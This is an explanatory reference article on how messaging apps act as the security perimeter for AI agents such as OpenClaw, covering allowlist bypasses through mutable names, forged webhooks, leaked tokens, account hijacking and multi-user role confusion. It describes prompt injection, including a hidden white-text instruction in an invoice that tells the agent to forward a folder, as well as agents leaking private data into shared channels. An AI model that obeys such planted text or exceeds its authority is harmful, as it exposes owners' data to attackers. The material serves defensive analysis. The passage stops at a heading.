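# Messaging apps as the security perimeter for AI agents: identity, permissions and data leaks

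## What is a security perimeter, and how did chat apps become one for AI agents?

A security perimeter is the boundary at which a computer system decides what to let in and what to trust. For most of the 1990s and 2000s, that boundary ran around an organisation's internal network, and a filtering device called a firewall guarded it. Many security professionals now think access to a file or service should depend on who is asking, verified for each request, rather than on which network the request comes from. This is the identity-as-perimeter principle, which the industry usually shortens to "identity is the new perimeter".

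An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act (read files, send messages, run commands) as well as answer. Agents that take orders through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord or Teams have spread quickly since late 2025. The owner, who set the agent up and controls its configuration, types a message on a phone, and a program on another computer carries it out. The chat app now does a job that a login screen used to do, because anyone who can write in the right chat may be able to use the agent's access to files, email and accounts.

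### The path of one message

OpenClaw is the obvious agent to follow because its code is open and researchers have studied it in detail. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. According to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, he wanted people to operate their computers by sending messages from their phones, and the first version ran on a Mac and took instructions over WhatsApp. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, so the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw two days later. In March it became the most-starred software project on the code-hosting site GitHub, and by late April it had more than 360,000 stars. Users star projects to bookmark them, so stars measure interest rather than use. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and plans for a foundation to look after the project followed.

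Suppose an owner sends OpenClaw a Telegram message asking it to find the March invoice in their documents and tell them the total. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes the components that the message then passes through.

A message to an agent starts from an account on a messaging platform. Telegram identifies each account by a number that the user cannot change. Each account also has a display name and a username, which the user can change. Telegram's servers pass the message to a channel adapter, the software that connects the agent to one messaging app. OpenClaw had adapters for 15 platforms in April 2026. The adapter either checks the platform for new messages at intervals or receives them as they arrive. It then compares the sender with an allowlist, the list of senders or groups whose messages the agent will process, and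 should block messages from strangers.

If the sender passes, the adapter computes a label for the conversation, called a session key, and hands the message to the central program, the Gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* specifies one Gateway per machine, which holds all the chat connections. The Gateway queues messages from the same conversation so that they run one at a time.

Next, a component called the agent runtime assembles the model's input. The new message comes after a file of standing instructions, the instructions for any installed "skills" (add-on packages, many by third parties) and the earlier conversation. The runtime sends all of this to the language model, which may run on the owner's hardware or at an outside provider.

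The model answers with a tool call, a structured request such as to search a folder. The runtime handles file reads and web fetches itself. Operating system commands go back through the Gateway to a privileged process on the owner's machine, which checks the command against a list of permitted ones, checks for approval, and runs it. Depending on the configuration, the command runs inside a container (a partly isolated environment) or directly on the machine with full access to its files. The result returns to the model, which may call more tools before it writes a reply. The reply goes back through the Gateway and the adapter to the Telegram chat.

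OpenClaw has two entrances with different requirements. To control the Gateway directly, a program must present a device identity and sign a random challenge, and a new device needs approval unless it connects from the same machine. A Telegram message carries no such proof. The adapter receives the sender's identifier from Telegram, and the rest of the run depends on that identifier being correct. The chat app has become a perimeter because the owner's allowlist relies on a login that took place earlier between a phone and Telegram's servers, without OpenClaw's involvement.

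### Three ways to connect an agent to a chat

The simplest arrangement is OpenClaw in a private chat. One person gives the agent instructions, it can reach mostly that person's own files and accounts, and nobody else reads its answers. Security therefore depends almost entirely on checking who sent each message.

A shared agent in a workplace channel, such as Anthropic's Claude Tag, takes requests from several people, so a list of permitted senders is no longer enough. Someone also has to decide whose permissions the agent uses. It can act with a particular user's permissions, which is called delegated access, or it can have an agent identity, with its own accounts and permissions separate from any user's. Other people in the channel can also read what the agent posts, so its answer to a finance manager could reveal a salary figure that half of the channel isn't entitled to see.

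The third arrangement gives an assistant access to a person's message history, as the ChatGPT plugin for Apple Messages does. The assistant uses the chats mainly as information, and the user can give it instructions outside the chat app. The user's friends have no authority over the assistant, and most of them don't know it exists. Yet the model may read messages from anyone who has ever written to the user.

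### Permission, and programs that misuse it for someone else

Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorization determines what that person or program may do. In the Telegram example, Telegram authenticates the owner at login, and OpenClaw's allowlist provides a crude form of authorization by limiting which accounts may give the agent orders. Least privilege is the rule that each person or program should have only the rights its task requires. For example, an agent that totals invoices needs to read one folder, but it doesn't need to delete anything in that folder or send email.

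Permission grants are decisions that give an agent access to data or actions. Software usually stores a grant as a token, a secret string that lets a program use an account or service without a password. Any program that holds the token can use it, and the token doesn't record whom the program is acting for at that moment.

That gap causes an old problem called the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate access for them. In the standard example, a compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also tell it where to save certain output. One user named the billing file in that same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it could not separate the access it had for keeping statistics from the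 access it needed to save the user's output.

Prompt injection causes the same confusion through ordinary text, placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The March invoice might contain an instruction, in white text on a white page, to forward the whole folder to an outside address. If the model follows it, the result is exfiltration, the movement of data to someone who should not have it. The sender check works as intended in this case, because the owner did send the original request from their own account.

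Li and colleagues treat prompt injection as an authorization bypass when the agent can reach private data, reads content from untrusted sources, and can communicate with or act on outside services. A personal agent that answers messages and reads email will normally meet all three conditions. Suwansathit and colleagues add that an attacker who controls what the model reads does not need to run any code or defeat any policy check first. They consider this a stage of attack with no counterpart in MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of intrusion techniques. They may be right about the catalogue, but the attack is not entirely new, since someone fooled the compiler in much the same way. The compiler could be misled only by a file name, however, whereas a language model can take an instruction from any passage it reads.

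### From the firewall to "identity is the new perimeter"

Companies adopted firewalls as they connected their internal networks to the internet around 1990. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023), a history based on archives and interviews, shows that engineers had doubts from the beginning. In 1990, Bill Cheswick, who built an early firewall gateway at AT&T, compared a network protected this way to a crunchy shell around a "soft, chewy centre". An attacker who got through the shell would meet little resistance inside. Firewalls spread anyway, largely because guarding one boundary took less work than configuring many separate machines properly.

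By the early 2000s, the network perimeter had many openings that let staff use outside systems and contractors use internal ones. Paul Simmonds, a former head of security at AstraZeneca, told Spencer and Pizio that the company had 137,000 active addresses inside its perimeter and about 2,500 firewall rules, none of them documented. In 2003, Simmonds and other security chiefs from companies such as BP, Royal Mail and Standard Chartered formed the Jericho Forum to campaign against relying on the network perimeter. Their ideas reached a wider public from 2004.

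The Forum called the change de-perimeterisation. The word is slightly misleading, because the Forum wanted to shrink perimeters until each one fitted around a single thing worth protecting. Its favourite image, from Royal Mail researcher Jon Measham, was a cash canister that stains the banknotes with ink when a thief breaks it open. The canister protects the money wherever it is, so the bank can put cash machines in places it could never fortify.

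In 2007 the Jericho Forum published eleven "commandments". One requires authentication and authorization to work beyond one's own area of control, so that one organisation can rely on another to identify people. An OpenClaw owner relies on Telegram's account numbers in this way. Another commandment asks for levels of trust to be declared and transparent before any transaction, but an allowlist holds only account numbers, with no record of how sure anyone is about the person behind each one.

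The Forum closed in October 2013. Dobson and Hietala (2013), writing for The Open Group, the standards consortium that the Forum belonged to, called de-perimeterisation an established fact and declared the mission accomplished. By then the idea was acquiring another name, "zero trust", which Kindervag (2010) had proposed in *No More Chewy Centers*, a report for the research firm Forrester. Under this model, security staff treat all network traffic as untrusted, whether it comes from inside or outside the network. They secure every resource regardless of its location, keep each user's rights to the minimum, and inspect and log all traffic. One of Kindervag's main examples was Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a software company that served the credit bureaus. Cummings had access to client passwords and sold credit reports to a crime ring. The thefts continued for two years after he left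 the job, and the US government put the number of stolen identities at about 30,000.

Kindervag was surprisingly sceptical about identity, given what the zero trust slogan later became. He wrote that identity in computer systems is "ultimately unknowable". People can forge network addresses, and they will hand over passwords at gunpoint. He therefore wanted to keep watching what users did after they logged in. Zero trust in its original form treated identity as one fallible check among several.

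In *BeyondCorp*, Ward and Beyer (2014) announced that Google was applying this approach to itself by removing its privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications onto the open internet. Under the paper's central rule, as quoted by Silicon Republic, access depends solely on device and user credentials, whether the employee is in the office, at home or in a coffee shop. A sender check on a Telegram message covers only the user's account number, not the device, so it cannot establish whether the phone is out of date, stolen or left unlocked on a café table.

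As the idea turned into a slogan, people tended to leave out the device. By 2018, "identity is the new perimeter" was a main talking point at Identiverse, an industry conference (IBM, 2018). Microsoft advises its Azure cloud customers to treat identity as the primary security perimeter, and a newer version of its advice adds explicit verification for every access request.

Kenneth Hartman, who teaches cloud security at the SANS Institute, a training organisation, argues in *Rethinking "Identity Is the New Perimeter"* that the phrase confuses two things. Identity defines who is making a request, he says, while the perimeter is the place where someone or something verifies it. Identities cross perimeters and cannot be perimeters themselves. The distinction is useful for agents because the identity check can happen well before the action that causes harm. OpenClaw checks the sender at the channel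 adapter, but any harm happens at the tool call, several steps later and after a language model has rewritten the request.

### A decision for each request

The fullest official account of the principle is from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose information security standards are used well beyond the United States. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) defines zero trust as a set of ideas for deciding each access request accurately and granting the least privilege necessary, on a network that one should assume an attacker has already entered. In May 2021 President Biden gave the heads of federal agencies 60 days to plan for adopting zero trust.

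The NIST model starts with a subject that wants to use a resource. The subject is a combination of user, application and device, and software can be one in its own right. Two components stand between subject and resource:

- The policy decision point decides. It weighs the organisation's access rules, what it has on record about the subject, the state of the device, and any other evidence, such as the time of the request or reports of current attacks. If the answer is yes, it issues the credentials for the session.
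- The policy enforcement point stands in front of the resource and opens, monitors and closes the connection according to that decision.

Rose and colleagues explain the purpose with the example of an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted equally. They call such an area an implicit trust zone. The checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, so the remedy is to move checkpoints closer to the things that need protecting and make each zone as small as possible. "Each request" is not strictly literal, since under the NIST text access is granted per session and the system may have evaluated the subject "sometime recently". But permission to use one resource must not automatically carry over to another.

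OpenClaw's path is much like the airport, with the sender check at the adapter as the checkpoint and the conversation behind it as the boarding area. A second check happens closer to the resources, when the privileged process examines a command before running it, but that check concerns the command and its approval status. Under the NIST model, a check in front of the documents folder would also verify who is requesting a file and whether that person may have it. Suwansathit and colleagues found no unified policy of this sort in OpenClaw, where each layer enforces trust in its own way and at its own point.

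Identity is still an attractive basis for securing chat apps. Rose and colleagues note that identity-driven controls suit cloud services on which an organisation cannot install its own security components, since it can still set rules according to who is asking. Slack, Teams and Telegram are services of that kind. But Rose and colleagues present identity as only one of three approaches, alongside dividing the network into small guarded segments and having software set up each connection individually, and they expect a full solution to contain elements of all three. Their principles apply to work within an organisation or between partners, not to anonymous or consumer-facing services, because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders. Somebody who runs a personal agent at home from a Telegram chat is outside that scope, and has no identity department, no inventory of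 approved devices and probably nobody reading the logs.

### Four conditions

The four conditions below would have to hold for a sender's identity to serve as the perimeter of an agent in a chat app. They are this reference's own way of sorting the evidence. Each builds on the ideas above, but no standards body has adopted them.

1. Nobody else can take over the identifier. The allowlist has to contain something that belongs to one account and stays with it. If the adapter matches senders by a name that users can edit, anyone who adopts the name inherits the right to give orders. This condition concerns the adapter and the platform's rules for handing out names and numbers.

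2. The account is in its holder's hands. An account number can be perfectly stable while the wrong person is typing. A thief with an unlocked phone, or a colleague at an open laptop, sends messages that carry the correct identifier, and the adapter has no means of telling the difference. This was Kindervag's worry about passwords.

3. The system that acts still knows which words came from whom. The adapter can identify the sender of a message with complete accuracy, and this is of little use if the information disappears once the message joins a web page, an invoice and other people's chat messages in the model's input. At the moment of the tool call, something has to connect the action with a person who was entitled to ask for it.

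4. The rights attached to the identity fit the task and the audience. This is least privilege with an addition for chats. An agent may have the right to read a document and still have no business posting its contents in a channel where twelve people can see them.

The first two conditions are familiar from online banking and other services with accounts, so there are decades of practice to draw on. Ordinary software mostly meets the third because programmers keep commands and data apart and treat any failure to do so as a bug. A language model receives both as one stretch of text, so developers have to build that separation around it. The fourth condition limits the damage when the others fail. If an agent can read only one folder and send nothing, an impostor who gets past the allowlist can see only that folder.

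## How does an agent check who is writing to it, and how have those checks failed?

The first two conditions are that nobody else can take over the identifier of the account behind a message, and that the account's holder controls the account. OpenClaw's public bug reports provide plenty of evidence on the first. The best evidence on the second comes from attacks on ordinary messaging accounts, most of which did not involve AI.

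### Private messages and the pairing code

OpenClaw applies one of four policies to private messages before the model sees them. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes their effects on a message from someone unknown:

| Policy | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Pairing (the usual default) | The sender gets a code, and OpenClaw ignores the message until the owner approves the sender |
| Allowlist | OpenClaw blocks the message and sends no code |
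| Open | OpenClaw accepts the message, provided the owner has also put a wildcard on the allowlist |
| Disabled | OpenClaw ignores all private messages, including those from people it knows |

Suppose the owner's sister writes to the agent's Telegram bot. The bot replies with a code. She reads it to the owner over the phone, and he types it into the command line of the machine that runs OpenClaw. After that, the adapter lets her messages through.

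According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, the code has eight characters, drawn from capital letters and digits but excluding 0, O, 1 and I, which people confuse. That leaves 32 symbols and 32^8, or about 1.1 trillion, possible codes. A code expires after an hour, and each of the agent's accounts can have at most three requests waiting at once. With three waiting, a random guess has about a 1 in 370 billion chance of matching one of them.

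Guessing a code would not help an attacker, because there is nowhere to enter it and the bot gives a code to any stranger who writes to it. The attacker needs the owner to approve the code, so the weak point is the owner's judgement. Someone could set their display name to that of the owner's sister, write to the bot on the day she is due to join, and wait. The code protects the owner if he accepts it only from her, over the phone or in person. But he can also copy the code from the list of waiting requests, or click Approve on OpenClaw's settings page after looking at the sender's details. He is then relying on recognising his sister's account number, which few people could do.

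A mistake in the first approval is the most serious. If OpenClaw has no registered owner, approving a sender through the command line makes that sender the owner, who can then change the configuration, restart the Gateway and approve commands. On the settings page, making the sender the owner requires ticking a separate box. Later approvals give access to private chat only.

Other agents use nearly the same scheme. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, pair their Telegram or Discord account by approving a code inside the running session. Hermes Agent, an open-source rival to OpenClaw, uses an eight-character code drawn from 32 symbols, with the same one-hour limit, according to a copy of its documentation hosted by Hugging Face. On Apple's iMessage, Claude Code skips the check for texts that users send to themselves, so anyone who can send messages from a user's Apple account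 can give it instructions.

### Groups and the mention rule

Approval to message an agent privately does not carry over to groups. OpenClaw's *Groups* describes three checks that run in a fixed order on group messages. OpenClaw first checks the group policy, then the lists of permitted groups and senders, and finally whether the message mentions the agent. The default policy is an allowlist, and an empty list blocks everyone. On most platforms, replying to one of the agent's messages counts as a mention, but it doesn't get a sender past the allowlist.

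The mention rule keeps an agent from answering every remark in a busy chat, but it doesn't verify who is writing, since anyone who can post can type the agent's name. In OpenClaw, the model can still read messages that don't mention the agent, because by default OpenClaw saves them as background for later requests. Its allowlists control who can trigger the agent but don't limit whose quoted or earlier messages the model reads.

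An owner can also set groups to "open", which drops the lists and leaves only the mention rule. OpenClaw considers this normal for a private room whose members the owner trusts, such as a family or a team. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a few workplace channels, including ClickClack, go further and trust every member of the workspace by default. As with the old network perimeter, access depends on being inside. That may suit a family, but in a company workspace with contractors and guest accounts, it creates the risk that Rose and colleagues illustrated with an airport boarding area, where everyone past the checkpoint is trusted.

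### Names in place of account numbers

A security advisory is a public notice that describes a software flaw and usually names the version that fixes it. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University classified all 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 119 concern the channel interface, where messages from chat platforms enter, second only to the Gateway, with 121.

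The closer reading covers an earlier snapshot from February, with 190 advisories, 35 of them on the channel interface. Of the 35, 13 are allowlist bypasses, 10 are failures to check that a message came from the platform, and 12 are cases where an adapter leaked secrets or passed on injected text. These proportions may not hold for the 119, since the later advisories came from more researchers who were looking for different things.

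The details of individual flaws are more useful than counts like these, which depend partly on how hard people looked. The first 73 advisories came from one coordinated audit, and by 11 May the total had passed 535, according to 360's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis*. CertiK, a security firm, counted more than 60 allowlist bypasses across over 20 platforms, but it covered a longer period and seems to have used a broader definition than the one behind the count of 13. An advisory doesn't mean that anyone used the flaw in an attack. The closed-source agents get much less public inspection, so OpenClaw's long list is weak evidence that it is less secure than they are.

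The simplest case comes from Nextcloud Talk, the chat function of a software package that organisations run on their own servers. Each account has a permanent ID and a display name, which its user can change at any time. An owner who wrote "alice" in the agent's allowlist meant the account with the ID alice. OpenClaw compared the entry with the sender's ID and, if that failed, with the sender's display name. Anyone with an account on the server could therefore change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders. The developers had added the comparison by name as a convenience, and their automated tests confirmed that it worked.

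OpenClaw made a less obvious mistake on Telegram by accepting usernames on its allowlist as well as permanent account numbers. Telegram usernames are unique, but a user can give one up and somebody else can then claim it. If an owner had authorised @alice and she gave up that username, the next person to claim it would be authorised without any change to the configuration. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28480* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, lists version 2026.2.14 as the first fixed version. In March, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of the flaw.

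Released names get taken, at least when they are valuable. When OpenClaw changed its name from Clawdbot in January, crypto scammers immediately seized the old @clawdbot handles on X and GitHub and used them to promote fake tokens to the project's more than 60,000 followers, according to Tenable. An ordinary person's Telegram handle won't attract that kind of attention, but someone who wants access to a particular agent might still watch for the handle to be released.

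Both repairs consisted mainly of deleting the code that compared senders by name. The check against the permanent ID already worked, and the name check only let in more people. On Telegram, the developers also reversed the automated test that had confirmed a listed username would get a sender in, so it now confirms that OpenClaw turns that sender away.

Deleting the comparison would have locked out everyone an owner had listed by username, so the developers added a repair command that looks up the Telegram account number for each listed username and saves it in the configuration. But if someone else took over the username @alice before the repair, the command saves the new holder's number and makes their access permanent. Owners who run the command should confirm each number with the person they meant to list.

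### Why the same mistake kept coming back

Suwansathit and colleagues blame the way the 15 adapters were built. Developers wrote each one separately from one platform's documentation, with no shared code for deciding which field identifies a person. The platforms all document which fields are permanent, but developers kept choosing the readable one, probably because an owner can check the spelling of "alice" more easily than a nine-digit number.

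The Texas A&M researchers argue that a single shared function would have prevented all 13 bypasses. That is probably a little optimistic, because someone would still have to specify which field is permanent on each platform and could get it wrong. But those choices would be in one place, where a reviewer could compare them.

Events after February support their diagnosis. Security engineer Philip Garabandic used an AI-driven tool to study OpenClaw's earlier flaws and search the rest of the code for the same patterns. IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) reports that he found five more cases. VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* places them in the adapters for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams. The developers fixed the Slack flaw (CVE-2026-53823) in version 2026.5.3. NVD (2026),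 the US government's vulnerability database, lists the Discord flaw (CVE-2026-53849) as fixed in version 2026.5.7, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) gives the same version for the Matrix fix.

Discord and Matrix had already been among the 13 bypasses in the February snapshot, so developers dealt with one mistake over mutable names in those two adapters and left another. Discord also had a related flaw, recorded in Vulners' *OpenClaw has a Discord `allowFrom` slug-collision authorization bypass*. OpenClaw simplified Discord names before comparing them, and two different names could become identical, so an outsider could match an `allowFrom` entry without copying anyone's exact name.

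Published descriptions of the Slack flaw disagree about how it worked. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53823*, OpenClaw compared the display name on each incoming message with the list, so an attacker could switch to a listed name, write to the agent and get in at once. VPN Central describes a weakness at startup, when the adapter looked up each listed name and stored the number of whichever account was using it. An attacker would then have to adopt the name and wait for a restart, but could change it back afterwards and keep the access. This attack would be harder to notice, because the list would contain a valid account number by the time anyone read the logs. Both descriptions could be right about different parts of the code. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026), an advisory on the flaw, is worded broadly enough to fit either.

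OSV lists the Slack flaw at 8.6 out of 10 for severity and GCVE lists the Telegram flaw at 6.9, although the underlying error is much the same. A Slack attacker needs an account in the workspace, which should make the attack harder. The higher score comes from an assumption that the intruder can then read and change a great deal. In practice that depends on what the owner lets the agent do, so neither score is much use for judging the risk to a particular installation.

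### How stable are the identifiers now?

SecureLayer7 reports that the Slack adapter now accepts only permanent user IDs unless the owner turns on the "dangerouslyAllowNameMatching" setting. Telegram's sender lists accept only numbers. But the identifiers in OpenClaw's current documentation vary by platform, and some can still pass to another person.

| Platform | Identifier on the list | Can another person end up with it? |
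| --- | --- | --- |
| Telegram, Discord | Account number | No |
| Slack | User ID | No, unless the owner turns on name matching |
| Signal | Phone number or permanent ID | The phone number can change hands |
| WhatsApp | Phone number | Yes, if the phone company reassigns it |
| Microsoft Teams | Email-style address, in OpenClaw's example | Yes, if the organisation reuses it |
| Matrix | Name plus server, such as @owner:example.org | It depends on who runs the server |

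Phone companies reassign disconnected numbers to new customers, who may then register them with WhatsApp. An owner who listed a friend's number two years ago could therefore have the same problem as the owner who listed @alice. This is less dangerous because an attacker can't normally choose which number the phone company assigns, but OpenClaw's WhatsApp lists still don't meet the first condition.

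The configuration rules that let an owner give individual group members different tools also still accept a username or display name in place of an account number. A rule that lets "Alice" run operating system commands would apply to anyone in the group who adopts that name. That person would first need permission to trigger the agent, but in an open group every member has it.

### A correct identifier and the wrong rule

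An adapter can identify the sender correctly and still give them too much access. In one flaw that GitLab lists, when an owner opened the agent to private messages from everyone on Slack, OpenClaw also let everyone run slash commands, the short typed orders that control the agent. An owner who wants the public to ask questions does not want them to administer the agent. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41341* (2026) describes a Discord flaw in which OpenClaw treated private group conversations as one-to-one chats and applied the wrong policy.

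The most worrying flaw of this type let a program without administrator rights change the list of who may write to the agent. OpenClaw normally requires those rights for such a change, but a program connected to the Gateway with lesser rights could make it by sending the /allowlist command as a chat message, according to GitLab's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* (2026). The command ran with the Gateway's authority, without checking who had sent it. This is a confused deputy, like the compiler with the billing file. The adapter would then check account numbers against a list that an intruder had altered.

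AISLE, a security firm that has reported many OpenClaw flaws, noticed the same pattern in its findings. The voice-call, Twitch and Nextcloud allowlists, the approval step for commands and the Gateway's identity checks each used separate code to decide whether someone was authorized, and each could wrongly authorize an attacker.

### Forged messages

In the cases so far, the chat platform correctly identified the sender. An adapter also has to check that a message really came from the platform. Some platforms deliver messages through a webhook, a web address where the adapter receives data from the platform. Anyone who finds that address can send data there too.

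Platforms sign the messages they send so that adapters can detect forgeries. In the common method, HMAC, the platform and the adapter share a secret key. The platform calculates a short code from the key and the message, and sends the code with the message. The adapter does the same calculation and rejects the message if its result differs. A forger without the key cannot produce the right code, and changing even one character of a genuine message makes its code invalid.

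If the adapter skips this calculation, permanent account numbers don't prevent forgery. The sender's number is just a field in the data, so a forger can fill in the owner's number. Account numbers aren't secret, so the forger may already know it. Ten of the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot describe failures of this kind, in the adapters for Slack, Discord, Matrix and the telephone services Twilio and Telnyx, among others.

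Several adapters deliberately exempted data from their checks if it seemed to come from the same machine, where an intruder would have little need to forge a chat message. But owners commonly receive internet traffic through a forwarding program on the machine, and everything it forwards appears to be local. Twilio's adapter had an option to skip the check for one such program, the free version of ngrok. The documentation called the option "less secure", which Suwansathit and colleagues think was much too mild. The fix was again to delete the exception.

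A signature also doesn't stop someone from resending a genuine message. CraftedSignal lists a replay flaw of this kind in how OpenClaw checked messages from Plivo, another telephone service. An attacker who replays a message can't change its words, but the replay could still matter if the message was an order to make a payment or place a call.

An adapter can avoid forged webhooks by connecting to the platform and fetching new messages. Claude Code's Telegram and Discord plugins work this way, according to Anthropic's *Channels reference*, so the user doesn't have to expose a web address where a stranger could send forgeries. This seems the better choice for a personal agent at home wherever the platform permits it.

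### Leaked bot tokens

On Telegram, an agent usually has its own account, called a bot, and the program that runs it uses a token to prove it may control the account. OpenClaw wrote these tokens into its detailed troubleshooting logs, which people often paste into public bug reports when they ask for help. Logging the tokens was one of the 12 disclosure and injection flaws in the February snapshot.

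Anyone who has the token can read what people send to the bot and write to the owner in the agent's name. They can't write to the agent as the owner, so the allowlist still works, but the owner has no comparable way to recognise the agent. A thief could reply to an ordinary request by asking for a password or for permission to install something, and the message would appear in the usual chat under the usual name.

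Besides appearing in logs, tokens can also be exposed on the owner's disk. The Cloud Security Alliance found that OpenClaw stored tokens and pairing records there unencrypted, so any program able to read the files could take them. OpenClaw has since moved the pairing records into a database, which it tells owners to treat as sensitive because it determines who can reach the agent. If the agent runs commands directly on the machine, it may well be able to open that database. An attacker who manipulates the agent through an email or a web page might then get it to add a new sender.

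### When the account is right and the person is wrong

Most messaging apps let people link additional devices, such as a laptop, to their account, and attackers have learned to link their own. In February 2025, Google's threat intelligence team reported that Russia-aligned hackers were doing this to Signal users, including Ukrainian soldiers. Signal users link a device by scanning a QR code with their phone. The hackers disguised their QR codes as group invitations or security alerts, and victims who scanned them linked the hackers' device to their own account. New messages then went to both the victim and the hackers. The hackers could read these messages without breaking Signal's encryption because the app treated their device as the victim's.

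The GhostPairing attack, which the security company Gen Digital described in December 2025, links an attacker's browser to a victim's WhatsApp account without the victim scanning a barcode. The victim gets a message about a photo from a friend's account, with a link to a page that imitates Facebook and asks for a phone number. The attacker enters this number in WhatsApp's procedure for adding a device, and WhatsApp issues a code. The fake page shows the victim that code as a verification step. Once the victim types it into WhatsApp, the attacker can read the victim's messages and send messages from the account, including the same photo message to the victim's friends.

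GhostPairing looks similar to the problem with OpenClaw's own pairing code. The attacker obtains a valid WhatsApp code from the real service and persuades the account holder to approve it, so making the code hard to guess doesn't prevent the attack.

Neither campaign targeted AI agents, as far as the reports show. But someone who links a device to an owner's WhatsApp account will also see the owner's chat with the agent. The earlier messages show what the agent can do and how the owner usually phrases requests. Any message the intruder then sends to the agent will come from the owner's number and pass every check in OpenClaw.

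SIM swapping also gives an attacker this power. The attacker persuades the phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card, receives the login code by text message, and registers the messaging account on another phone. WhatsApp then logs the victim out, so they will probably notice within hours. An intruder who uses a linked device may stay for months, because the victim's phone keeps working normally. A PIN for new registrations helps against SIM swaps, and checking the list of linked devices now and then helps against the other attack, but neither helps against someone who picks up an unlocked phone.

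OpenClaw's *Security and access control* recommends separate accounts for the agent in most setups, including a separate phone number, so that the owner can cut the agent off without disturbing their own accounts. This limits the damage if the agent goes wrong, but the owner still gives it orders from a personal account, and an intruder in that account can do the same.

### A second check outside the chat

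Many agents ask for confirmation before they do something dangerous, but they often ask in the same chat where they receive orders. Nous Research's *Security* describes how Hermes Agent sends the command to the conversation and runs it if the user replies "yes" or "ok". Claude Code can also relay permission requests to a chat, where anyone on the allowlist of permitted senders can answer them. Confirmation in the chat can catch a mistake by the model, but it can't stop an intruder in the owner's account, who can give an order and approve it a few seconds later.

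The remedy is to confirm sensitive actions somewhere that a chat login doesn't give access to, such as the computer that runs the agent or a separate app that holds its own key and asks for a fingerprint. OpenClaw already has most of the parts for this. Its phone app connects to the Gateway as a registered device with its own key, and by default it is allowed to approve commands. Someone who took over the owner's Telegram account would not have that key.

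An optional OpenClaw plugin can undo this separation by letting an owner register a new phone through Telegram. The owner sends /pair to the agent, which replies with a setup code. On a secure connection, the code gives full administrator rights by default, and the official phone app normally needs no further approval. An intruder in the owner's Telegram account could presumably send /pair too, but they would have to use the code within ten minutes and reach the Gateway over the network, which many home setups prevent. If they succeeded, their device would keep its access even after the owner recovered the Telegram account. An owner can keep a second check that is independent of Telegram by registering devices at the computer and leaving the plugin off.

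A second check is most inconvenient when chat agents are most useful. Someone messaging an agent from a train can't use a confirmation that only works at their computer. A separate app on the phone is more convenient, but if a thief has the unlocked phone, the fingerprint check is the only remaining protection. Overnight jobs have nobody to confirm them. Hermes waits 300 seconds for an answer by default and then refuses, so an owner who answers too late has to ask again.

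An extra check is easiest to accept for changes to the perimeter itself, such as adding a sender or device or editing the configuration. Most owners make these changes a few times a year, and an intruder who can make even one may keep access for good. Payments and deletions are more frequent but probably still worth the interruption. Reading is much harder to cover, because an agent that asked for a fingerprint before opening each email would be slower than opening the emails by hand. An intruder in the owner's account could ask for a summary of the last month's email and read it in the chat, and few owners would have a check that stops this.

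## When several people share a chat with an agent, whose instructions does it follow?

An agent in a group chat can act on the wrong person's request even when it has the correct sender for every message. The adapter controls whose messages reach the agent, but the language model usually handles conflicting requests and requests from one person for information that only another may have. To do this well, the model has to keep track of who said what, which is the third condition for identity to work as a perimeter. Outsiders can undermine that condition by planting text for the agent to read, but it can also fail when everyone in the chat belongs there.

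### Everyone becomes one "user"

Software sends text to a chat model in labelled blocks called roles. The system role holds the standing instructions, the user role holds what the person typed, and the assistant role holds the model's earlier replies. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, note that the interfaces they tested offered a single user role for all the people in a conversation. If a finance director and an intern both write in a channel, the software puts both messages in the same user block and distinguishes them only by the name in front of each, so the format doesn't separate the two people the way it separates system text from user text.

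OpenClaw works much like this. Its adapter checks the sender's account number against the allowlist. OpenClaw then adds details about the sender and the conversation to the start of the user message, where the model can read them, and removes them before showing the chat history to people. Unless the owner has restricted tools by sender, those details affect what the agent does only if the model takes them into account.

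Yang and colleagues trace the problem to training. Developers mostly train chat models on conversations with one user, then reward answers with a single quality score that doesn't specify which person the answer is good for. Models therefore get little practice at refusing one person in order to serve another. The explanation is plausible, but nobody can test it properly until an interface offers a separate role for each person. Labeling speakers more clearly probably won't be enough. Yang and colleagues tried three label styles (a phrase such as "Alice says", a name with a colon, and formal tags), and the models' ability to keep secrets from the wrong people hardly changed.

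OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. It describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". OpenClaw supports a single operator or a team whose members trust each other, and says everyone else should run separate Gateways. By default, an agent that runs outside a sandbox can search the transcripts of other users' sessions on the same Gateway. Even colleagues who trust each other with a project plan may not want to reveal their salaries to each other.

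### Twenty researchers and six agents

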